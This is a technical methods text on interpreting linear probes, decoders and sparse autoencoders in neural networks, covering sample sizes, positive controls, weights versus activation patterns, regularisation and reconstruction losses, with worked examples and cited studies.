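| Comparison | Gap in accuracy in the pilots | Recommended training size | Size at which power was sufficient |
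|---|---|---|---|
| BERT against a damaged copy, detecting swapped words | 0.088–0.149 | 17,000–50,000 | about 1,000 |
| BERT against word embeddings, detecting tense | 0.009–0.049 | 158,000–4.6 million | about 16,000 |
| Linear probe against one hidden layer, detecting swapped words | 0.007–0.022 | 0.8–7.8 million | not reached at 65,500 |

The recommended sample sizes were always large enough where a difference existed, but at least ten times larger than necessary. They also vary widely between pilots, because the formula divides by the square of a small and noisy gap. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the last comparison had no real difference to detect, which makes its recommended sample size meaningless.

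The formula also does not provide the guarantee it appears to, because Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible linear probes. They use 2³² × (D + 1), where D is the length of the activation vector and each weight can take 2³² values. The correct number is 2³² raised to the power D + 1, since every weight can vary independently. With this correction, a gap of 0.13 on BERT would require about eight million training examples instead of 22,000. The power simulation does not depend on the bound, so it is the more useful part of the method. A researcher can run it on pilot data and collect more examples until the power is high enough.

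### When a probe finds nothing

A loss no better than the null loss may mean that the activations lack the information, or that the probe was too weak or had too little data to find it. To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher can run a positive control, training the same kind of probe on the same amount of data to find something the activations should contain. If the probe misses that too, its failure to find the concept of interest is almost no evidence that the activations lack it.

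In Sion's experiment with paired networks, the probe had to choose between two possible continuations of the rejected route. On the first 2,000 networks, it was right 47.9% of the time, which is about chance. This didn't settle whether the model represents the route it rejects, because the probe also failed a positive control. In the control, the probe had to pick out the first state on the chosen route from twelve candidates, even though the prompt states it outright. It was right only 39.9% of the time, and Sion had required 80% in advance.

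Sion then examined a different layer and varied the training size. With about 218 training networks, accuracy on the positive control was 0.394. It rose to 0.621 with 421 networks and 0.752 with 852, and was still rising. The probe had failed largely because of too little data and the choice of layer. After Sion added 3,000 networks and used the positive control to choose the layer, accuracy on that control reached 0.886 on new groups of networks. Accuracy on a second control, identifying how the chosen route continued, reached 0.756.

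With this better probe, accuracy on the rejected route was 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557. This result is much more informative than the first because it makes a large effect unlikely for this probe and prompt arrangement, though it doesn't rule out a small one. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy were about 0.52, a further test with 600 groups of networks would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the effect, and decided not to run it.

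The main test's result also doesn't show that the information is absent under other conditions. That test deliberately prevented the activations for the candidate states from reflecting the relevant rules. When the prompt gave the rules before the candidates, so that the activations could reflect them, accuracy on the rejected route was 0.703.

A positive control is most useful when it is about as hard as the real task. Finding a state that the prompt names is easier than working out where a rejected route leads, so a probe could pass that control and still miss the information under study. Identifying how the chosen route continues is a closer match, but information about the model's own choice may be easier to read than information about a route it rejected.

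## What the probe's weights show

Researchers often interpret a probe's weights after finding a low test loss, but a low loss is not enough to show how the network represents the concept. Accurate predictions can require large weights on neurons, the network's individual units, that contain no information about the concept. So where the entries of the activation vector are neurons, a large weight does not establish that a neuron carries the concept, and the whole weight vector is not necessarily the direction in which the network represents it.

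### Large weights without any signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this point about brain recordings, where researchers had been treating classifier weights as maps of brain function. Their simplest example has two measurement channels, but it applies equally to two neurons. The first contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, and the second contains only the disturbance:

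x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Suppose one neuron's activation is x₁ = s + d and another's is x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is independent noise. The variance of s is 1 and the variance of d is 9. A probe on the first neuron alone explains 10% of the variance of s, and a probe on the second explains none. A probe on both explains all of it by computing x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the noise. Its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size even though only the first neuron contains the signal, so the size of a weight doesn't show how strong the signal is in that neuron.

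*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls an input like x₂ a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that suppressors also mislead common methods for explaining more complicated models.

A suppressor can get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages in the first channel but not in the second, and the channels' noise is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

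Small weights can also mislead. If x₁ = s and x₂ = s + d, the best weights are 1 and 0, although the second neuron also contains the signal. The sign of a weight can mislead as well. If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = s + 2d, the best readout is 2x₁ − x₂, which gives the second neuron a negative weight even though its activity rises with the signal.

### Weights and activation patterns

To find out where a signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights w into an activation pattern:

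a = Σw / Var(w·x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one neuron and the probe's output, divided by the variance of the output. This is how much the neuron typically changes when the output rises by one. In the first example, the neurons have variances of 10 and 9 and a covariance of 9, so the pattern is (10 − 9, 9 − 9) / 1 = (1, 0). Only the first entry is nonzero, which is correct because only the first neuron carries the signal.

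An encoding probe, a regression that predicts each activation from the original probe's output, gives the same numbers. For a least-squares probe with one target, the pattern is also proportional to each neuron's covariance with the labels, which a researcher can calculate without training a probe. If the labels are yes or no, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the two classes' average activations.

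A researcher needs the weights to detect a concept in new activations, for example to monitor a chatbot, because they cancel the disturbance, but needs the pattern to find out which neurons vary with the concept. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain–computer interface, which only has to decode correctly, with a surgeon, who has to know where it is safe to cut. But even the pattern shows only where the concept appears in a network, not whether later layers use it.

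Haufe and colleagues compared weights and patterns in 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true location of the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic-regression classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Converting the weights into patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the plain covariance of each channel with the labels did about as well.

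Patterns can also mislead. A pattern from an inaccurate probe will partly show noise. If two concepts occur together in the data, the pattern for one also highlights neurons that respond to the other. Because covariance grows with a neuron's variance, a highly variable neuron can dominate the pattern even if it correlates only slightly with the probe's output. Haufe and colleagues suggest also looking at correlations in that case.

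In language models, weights and patterns can point in very different directions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 linear probes on activations from two models' step-by-step reasoning. Each probe predicted whether an activation would produce the correct answer if copied into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference between class averages had a cosine of 0.99, but a value this high is almost mathematically guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that either direction is meaningful.

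A low loss does not identify a unique direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and vectors built from class differences pointed in different directions but classified three types of failure with similar accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%).

The difference matters more when researchers want to change a model's behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions ranging from a probe that corrects for correlated noise to the plain difference between class averages, and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. Directions near the probe end detected the concepts best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between averages.

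The researchers then added each direction to the activations, choosing strengths that gave every direction the same side effect on unrelated text. The best truthfulness detector changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best detector had about the same effect as the difference between averages. A direction between the two had 27 to 56% more effect, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for detection and steering. The difference between averages is a sensible starting point for an intervention, though not always the best direction.

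### The weight on one direction

In the examples so far, there is a good reason for every weight in the probe. With limited data, large weights can also arise by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) calculates how large these chance weights become for probes that predict a quantity.

Their calculation uses the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions along which the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Activations vary most along the first component and least along the last. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component and fⱼ its label, both with their means subtracted. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, fitting the probe splits into a separate problem for each component, and the weight w on this one minimises

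Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The second term is the penalty that ridge regression adds. The researcher chooses its coefficient λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ, and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Now suppose the component has nothing to do with the label. Its covariance with the label in a sample will still not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the label. Least squares divides this by σ_v², so the weight on an unrelated component has a typical size of

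σ_f / (σ_v √n)

The less the activations vary along the component, the larger this weight becomes, without any upper limit. Here is an invented example with 8,000 examples and labels with a standard deviation of 1:

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with label | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the label | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| Unrelated and quiet | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.009 |

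Emneby and colleagues measure how much of a probe lies along a direction by the direction's weight share, which is the fraction of the probe's squared weights that falls on it. In this example, the quiet component has a weight share of 95% under least squares and about 0.1% under ridge regression, while the weight on the related component hardly changes.

A component's share of the probe's weight can differ greatly from its share of the prediction. Each component contributes variance w²σ_v² to the probe's output, which is 25% of the label variance for the related component but only one part in 8,000 for the quiet one. The quiet component therefore dominates the probe's direction but contributes almost nothing to its accuracy.

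With ridge regression, the typical weight on an unrelated component cannot exceed σ_f / (2√λ), which is 0.05 here, and it approaches zero for very quiet components. As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the probe's direction approaches Haufe's activation pattern for least squares. Intermediate values of λ give directions between the least-squares probe's direction and that pattern.

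A moderate penalty does not remove suppressors, however. In the first two-neuron example, with λ/n = 0.1, the weights change from 1 and −1 to 0.83 and −0.82. This fits Haufe and colleagues' view that regularisation, such as this penalty, does not make weights interpretable. Ridge regression mainly removes large weights on directions where activations vary little, but the disturbance in that example has high variance.

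### Accurate probes that barely affect the output

Emneby and colleagues then tested whether the weights that ridge regression suppresses matter for claims about what a network uses. They compared three directions for the same concept, found by a least-squares probe, a ridge probe, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS adjusts a direction until changing the activations along it has the intended effect on the network's output. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the output after a change and the output that would be correct. For ridge regression, they tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

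Their first network was a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. The concept was the belief state, the probabilities of the three hidden states given the symbols so far. The researchers could calculate the correct prediction for any belief state exactly, so they knew what the network should output after each change. They fitted the probes on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols.

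The second network was Llama-2-7B, and the concept was a person's year of birth. The researchers used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took the activations from layer 8. They replaced one person's value along the direction with another person's, then compared the decade the model predicted with the second person's decade. The labels had a variance of 1, so the probe loss equals the share of that variance the probe leaves unexplained.

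| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
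| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The belief state has more than one dimension, so the first three rows describe planes instead of single directions. The probe losses for DAS come from a linear readout that the researchers fitted afterwards.

On the hidden Markov model, the least-squares probe had a loss 42 times lower than the ridge probe's, but changing the activations along the least-squares probe's directions barely changed the output. Testing on unseen sequences would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers held out some sequences, the least-squares probe still had the lower loss on them (0.00043 compared with 0.0049), and changing the activations along its directions still had almost no effect on the output.

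One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weights of the least-squares probe. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error in the network's arithmetic. Emneby and colleagues do not establish why this direction covaries with the belief state, but chance sampling cannot be the reason, because the main dataset contains every sequence.

The size of the weights helps explain why the intervention failed. When a probe has very large weights, a tiny change to the activations can set the probe's output to any desired value, and a change that small barely affects the network's later layers. A larger change might affect the network's output, but it would move the activations to values they never take in normal operation.

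On Llama-2-7B, the ordinary test on unseen data did show that the least-squares probe had overfit. The probe had 4,096 weights and the dataset had 8,000 examples, the same sizes as in the earlier calculation where a probe explained half the variation in meaningless labels. When the researchers trained the probe on 80% of the data, its loss was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's loss was 0.27 on the training examples and only slightly higher, 0.28, on the rest.

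Swapping values along the least-squares direction left the intervention loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction or the DAS direction roughly halved the loss. The typical error fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best direction, from DAS, gave only partial control over the model's answer. The DAS direction also decoded birth years poorly, leaving 69% of their variation unexplained.

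Emneby and colleagues considered whether many quiet components could matter together even if none mattered alone. They ran DAS again on Llama, restricting it to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, and found no direction that affected the output. These components held only 34.8% of the squared weights, so the test left out most of the probe.

The ridge probe largely ignored the highest-variance component, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. But too strong a penalty made the probe worse. As λ increased, the probe loss on the fitted data rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again. High-variance components may partly explain this. By the formula above, the highest-variance component would have a chance covariance with the label of about 1.8 even if it were unrelated to the label, while the ridge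 direction's covariance with the label cannot exceed its standard deviation of only 1.96.

The mathematics shows that least squares can give large weights to irrelevant directions, but the evidence that ridge regression finds the directions the network uses is experimental and comes from two networks, only one of which is a language model. The analysis also covers only regression probes for quantities, whereas most probing studies use logistic regression on class labels. The researchers chose λ by its effect on the output, so the results do not show that choosing it in the usual way, by the loss on unseen data, would work as well. On the hidden Markov model, choosing between the two probes by that loss would have selected the one with almost no effect.

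### Quiet directions and wrong labels

Low-variance directions cause a related problem for classifiers when some training labels are wrong. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on three frozen image networks, using 5,000 images from ten categories. They deliberately mislabelled some of the training images and restricted each probe to a chosen number of the highest-variance principal components.

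When 40% of the training labels were wrong, a probe on all 1,280 components of the network EfficientNet-B0 was 49.0% accurate on correctly labelled test images, while a probe on only the 60 loudest components was 85.0% accurate. With correct training labels, the probe did best with all the components, at 88.8%. In all three networks, the 40 loudest components contained at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages, so the rest added little signal but gave the probe many extra ways to fit the wrong labels.

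Part of the improvement came from having fewer weights. Random projections to fewer dimensions produced 27 of the 36 points of accuracy gained on EfficientNet-B0, and just over half of the gain on the other two networks. Wang and Zhang recommend the method only as a diagnosis. When they used a small set of correct labels to tune the penalty on large weights, probes on all the components outperformed the restricted ones in every comparison. The gain was also much smaller on a dataset with 100 categories, at most five points, and they did not test language models.

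### Sparse probes and "concept neurons"

Some researchers look for a small set of neurons that carries a concept. They often use an L1 penalty, λΣ|wᵢ|, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and treat the neurons with nonzero weights as the ones that matter. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons could reliably predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

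Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty is unstable when the neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.95, all variables have a variance of 1, and the probe minimises half the mean squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.3. In one sample, the neurons' correlations with the label are 0.60 and 0.58. The probe gives the first neuron a weight of 0.60 − 0.3 = 0.30. The second neuron's remaining covariance with the label is then 0.58 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.295, which is below 0.3, so its weight is exactly zero. If the two correlations are swapped in another sample, the probe selects only the second neuron.

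A ridge penalty favours sharing the weight instead, because two weights of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5, while weights of 1 and 0 have a sum of squares of 1. An L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, so small chance differences in the sample determine which one results.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested the claim about hallucination neurons on two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that a model always or never answered correctly. They then trained an L1 probe on measurements of 348,160 neurons.

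The probes did detect hallucinations. For Gemma, AUROC was 0.811 on general trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches, with between four and nine neurons selected. Further checks on Gemma showed that the choice of neurons was much less reliable:

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also among the top neurons with an L2 penalty |
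|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (separate run) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the probe had left out. The overlap between resamples is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. With an overlap of 0.47, two sets of ten neurons would share about six. The L2 penalty is the one used in ridge regression.

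The biomedical and web-search selections had no neurons in common, yet the probe trained on web searches reached an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions. Different neurons can evidently provide much of the same signal, so it can be read from neurons other than those selected. A small selection also doesn't mean that few neurons carry the signal, because a stronger penalty would select fewer neurons from the same network.

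Cavus and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which suggests that more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons. They accept that the selected neurons help to detect hallucinations and have some causal effect, but reject the stronger claim that the model encodes hallucination uniquely in these neurons. Their conclusion is reasonable, although their cut-offs for the checks are rules of thumb and both models belong to the same family.

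### Checking the weights

Before fitting a probe with a penalty on its weights, researchers should standardise the activations by scaling each entry to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training set. Otherwise a neuron with values ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger for the same effect, and that larger weight is penalised more. Even after standardising, the activations may vary very little along some directions. If two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.99, for example, the activations have a variance of only 0.01 along the direction of their difference.

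The next check is to refit the probe on different samples and compare the resulting directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) retrains each probe on 200 resamples of its training data and counts the direction as stable if its average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. The check matters there because each probe has 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples. Resamples overlap heavily with the original data, so separate subsets are a harder test. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different sets of 500 comments had an average cosine of only 0.25.

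Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes five times, with any two training sets sharing three quarters of the questions. For the least similar pair, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. For the patterns it was 0.99, so a claim about the direction in which the classes differ would be safer if based on the patterns. A stable direction can still be irrelevant, though, since refitting on the complete set of hidden Markov sequences would return the same ineffective probe every time.

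An ordinary cosine can also make two probes look more different than they are. Suppose two researchers fit least-squares probes to the two components in the invented example, and chance gives the quiet component a weight of 1.12 in one probe and −1.12 in the other. The cosine between the probes is about −0.90, as if they measured opposite things, yet their outputs have a correlation of 0.999. The Mahalanobis cosine avoids this problem by weighting the comparison with the covariance matrix of the activations:

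uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the outputs of probes u and v on the data that Σ describes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to compare probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements. This similarity between two probes predicted how well one would work on the other's data, with an R squared of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

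*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to other models and concepts. R squared was above 0.93 in every setting for the Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine. The relationship was weaker when the reference probe was a plain difference between class averages, and in simulations when the classes were unbalanced or hard to separate. The method explains why probes transfer, but it does not replace testing them because it needs labelled data from the new task to train the reference probe.

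A study that interprets a probe's direction should report the variance of the activations along it, wᵀΣw / wᵀw, and the average variance per dimension. If the variance along the direction is very low, the direction may be mostly noise, as it was for the least-squares probe on Llama, where the variance was 0.021 compared with 3.83 for the ridge probe. Higher variance doesn't always mean a better probe, though. In the ridge probes of Emneby and colleagues, the variance kept rising with λ even after the penalty had become too strong and the intervention loss was getting worse.

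## Reading the losses of decoders

A probe predicts a label that the researcher chose. A decoder usually has a much larger target, such as a patch of an image, a whole activation vector or an answer in words. Its loss is an average over everything in that target, so it can be low even if the decoder misses the one concept the researcher cares about. What a low loss supports depends mainly on what the decoder rebuilds:

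| The decoder rebuilds | A low loss supports the claim that | It can also arise from |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | the layer keeps most of the input's variation | a layer wide enough to copy its input |
| A physical property of the input | the property is decodable | anything that misleads an ordinary probe |
| Activations, from named features | the features account for most of the variation in the activations | unnamed properties that correlate with those features |
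| Activations, from a sparse code | a few directions at a time approximate the activations | structure that random weights also preserve |
| An answer in words | someone with the activations and the decoder's knowledge could give the answer | the decoder's knowledge, or the text of the prompt |

### Rebuilding the input

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of its input each layer of an image network preserves. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time, turning each patch x, a vector of d numbers, into a vector z with one number per filter. For each layer, they collected z for 40,000 patches and fitted a linear decoder x̂ = Wz + b by least squares. Least squares has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a training run going well. They define a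 layer's recoverability as the decoder's R squared on 8,000 other patches.

In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, recoverability was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 in the last, excluding layers whose filters cover a single position. Much of this drop reflects how far each layer has to compress its input, so the drop alone doesn't show that the networks discard detail as they form concepts. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression as the number of principal components that hold 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of filters. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical dimensions but compression ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. Their recoverabilities are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, so the layer with the least to compress has the highest score.

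In 10 of 13 models, trained layers preserved less of their input on average than layers with random weights that received the same patches. The differences (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on small images. Three of the ten negative differences are smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues treat as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder. Still, training often raises reconstruction loss, so a low loss cannot be taken as a sign of learning.

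Training can also change a network while leaving the difference near zero, because its effects can offset each other. In ResNet50, the average difference was −0.003. Giving random layers only the directions of the trained weight matrices (their singular vectors) raised recoverability by 0.035. Giving them only the trained strengths of those directions lowered it by 0.021, and matching only how often each output is active lowered it by 0.022.

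Comparison with random layers also showed that the gap in recoverability between tasks comes from the inputs that reach the layers, not from what the layers do with them. Averaged over all layers, the gap between a task with 10 categories of image and one with 100 was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. Without this comparison, a reader could wrongly conclude that the harder task made the last layer of the network VGG16 discard more, because its recoverability was 0.98 after training on 10 categories and 0.75 after training on 100.

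To test whether a linear decoder was too weak, the researchers added a hidden layer up to 16 times as wide as z. For layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept improving, so the linear score is only a lower bound on what a decoder could recover. In 18 of 20 cases, the difference between trained and random weights had the same sign with the linear decoder as with the widest one.

They also trained decoders on shuffled targets, pairing each z with the wrong patch. They had required in advance that R squared on these targets stay below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, and that widening the decoder from 4 to 16 times change R squared on the real targets by less than 0.01 in at least 80%. The paper reports that both requirements failed, with the first condition holding in 58% of cases and the second in 63%.

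With shuffling, the widest decoder's R squared averaged 0.124 on new patches. It should have been about zero, because memorised pairs don't help there. The null loss may be the cause. If the variance is calculated around a single mean for the whole patch instead of a separate mean for each entry, a decoder that ignores z and outputs each entry's mean will score above zero. All the recoverabilities would then be somewhat too high, but the sign of a difference between two encoders on the same patches would not change.

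### Writing a concept as a loss

A decoder can also target a physical property. Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025), in *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, studied a network that sorts signals from a neutrino detector, called hits, by the kind of particle that caused them. NuGraph2 links the hits in a graph and passes information between linked hits in five steps. The researchers attached one-layer decoders at successive stages, each of which outputs a probability for five classes of particle. They then expressed three concepts by changing what the cross-entropy counts:

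- Track detection merges the two classes that leave straight tracks, minimum ionising and highly ionising particles, and asks whether a hit belongs to either.
- Track separation uses only hits from those two classes and asks which of them is correct.
- Michel electron accuracy uses only hits from Michel electrons, the rarest class.

Suppose a minimum ionising particle caused a hit, and the decoder gives that class a probability of 0.50, the highly ionising class 0.40 and the other three 0.10 in total. For track detection, the correct answer has a probability of 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90, so the loss is 0.105. For separation, only the two track classes matter, so the probability is 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 and the loss is 0.588. This output is therefore good evidence that the network has learned to detect tracks, but poor evidence that it has learned to separate the two track classes.

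The method lets researchers test concepts that have no labels, but every custom loss has its own null loss. For the Michel electron loss, the null loss is zero, because every example has the same correct answer and a decoder can always answer "Michel" without using the activations. The Michel electron loss is informative only if the decoder trains on all the classes, and even then researchers should report it with the rate at which the decoder mislabels other hits as Michel electrons.

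All three losses fell roughly exponentially over the steps, and the loss for tracks was almost level by the second step. Voetberg and colleagues infer that tracks are the easiest of the three concepts and that more steps would add little. The second inference is better supported, because a flattening curve shows that the decoder has stopped improving, but judging how much of the concept it can read requires a comparison with the null loss. The study also reports no random-weight control for these decoders, and passing information between neighbouring hits might lower the losses even in an untrained network.

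In the same study, the silhouette score for Michel electrons, which measures how tightly the examples of a class cluster together, fell from 0.0098 before the first step to 0.0034 after the last. The researchers take this as a failure to encode Michel electrons, although the decoder's loss for them improved. The score can fall while the loss improves because a decoder needs only one direction that separates a class, while a silhouette score depends on distances in all directions.

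### Predicting activations from named features

Ordinary probes can't show how much of a representation a concept accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model. The best probe for speaker identity had a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, and the best for phones, the individual sounds of speech, reached 70.3%. This does not mean that speakers shape the representation more than sounds do, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, and a probe can easily read a concept that accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. For example, suppose a voice property exactly sets one coordinate, which has a variance of 1, and the total variance of the activations is 100. A probe can read the property perfectly, although it accounts for only 1% of the variance.

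An encoding probe measures that share by running the regression backwards. Shen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They describe each sampled moment of speech by named groups of features: acoustics (such as pitch), phones, the speaker, grammar and the word being spoken.
2. They fit a ridge regression that predicts the activations from all the groups together, and calculate its unexplained share on held-out data.
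3. They remove one group, choose the ridge penalty again and refit.
4. The increase in the unexplained share is that group's contribution beyond the remaining groups.
5. They also remove two groups together, since correlated groups can stand in for each other.

In an invented example, the unexplained share is 0.40 with all the features, 0.50 without words, 0.42 without grammar and 0.60 without either. Words contribute 0.10 that no other features explain, and grammar contributes 0.02. Removing both raises the unexplained share by 0.20, so the remaining 0.08 is variation that either group can explain.

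In every layer of the basic wav2vec2 model, removing acoustics or phones raised the unexplained share more than removing the speaker did. The probe accuracies suggest the opposite order. In a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the speaker contributed even less, and phones contributed more in the upper layers.

In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, by contrast, removing acoustics or phones barely changed the unexplained share from about layer 7 on, while removing the speaker pushed it close to 1. Ordinary probes could still read phones from the top layers with better-than-baseline accuracy. A low probe loss there correctly shows that phones are decodable, but the layers hold almost nothing except speaker identity.

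That last result may not be typical of speaker models. The researchers fine-tuned this version on the same collection of recordings they used for the encoding probe. Another speaker-identification model, fine-tuned on different recordings, gave results much like the basic model's. The researchers suggest that the difference in recordings or in the fine-tuning process could explain this.

Encoding probes can also provide evidence against the objection that a grammar probe merely recognises words. In BERT and in the speech models, removing the grammar features raised the unexplained share even when the word features remained, so words as described by those features cannot account for everything that grammar predicts. Removing the word features raised it more, but that ranking is less certain because the word features have 100 dimensions and a larger group can account for more variation. When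 Shen and colleagues compressed the word features to 25 dimensions, the features kept only about 57% of their contribution. Comparing the same group across models is therefore safer than comparing different groups within one model. Shuffling features instead of removing them, which keeps the number of features constant, gave almost the same results.

An encoding probe still only measures correlations. Its results depend on which features the researcher included, and as with any squared-error measure, the unexplained share of the variance mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most.

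### Sparse autoencoders and their residuals

Researchers who do not want to name the features in advance often train a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds an activation vector h from a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b)
ĥ = W_dec z + c

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared length of the residual h − ĥ. A low loss shows that sums of a few learned directions come close to the activations. It doesn't show that each latent corresponds to one concept, as researchers hope.

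An autoencoder can have a low average loss and still miss a rare concept. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens and adds a component of length a to the activations there, perpendicular to everything else. It contributes p(1 − p)a² to the total variance. If p is 1 in 10,000, a² is 50 and the total variance is 100, an autoencoder that misses the concept completely loses only 0.005% of the variance. But on the tokens where the concept occurs, missing it adds a squared error equal to half the total variance. Calculating the loss separately on examples that contain the concept makes this error visible.

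Experiments with known directions confirm that a sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in activations without recovering the directions that generated them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Korznikov and others, who generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared much more often than others. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every direction appeared equally often, they explained about 67% of the variance and recovered only three directions. The failure rate depends on the method, since another kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the equal-frequency case.

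In real models, the residual is often large. Autoencoders that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35%. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and others fitted the unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. On this curve, the share never falls below 0.186 however many latents are used, but that limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested and may not hold for other methods.

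A small part of the variance can also matter more to the output than the rest. Shi and colleagues report a study that split each concept vector into two parts, one linked to the words the model was likely to produce and one containing the rest. The first part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the second part was swapped.

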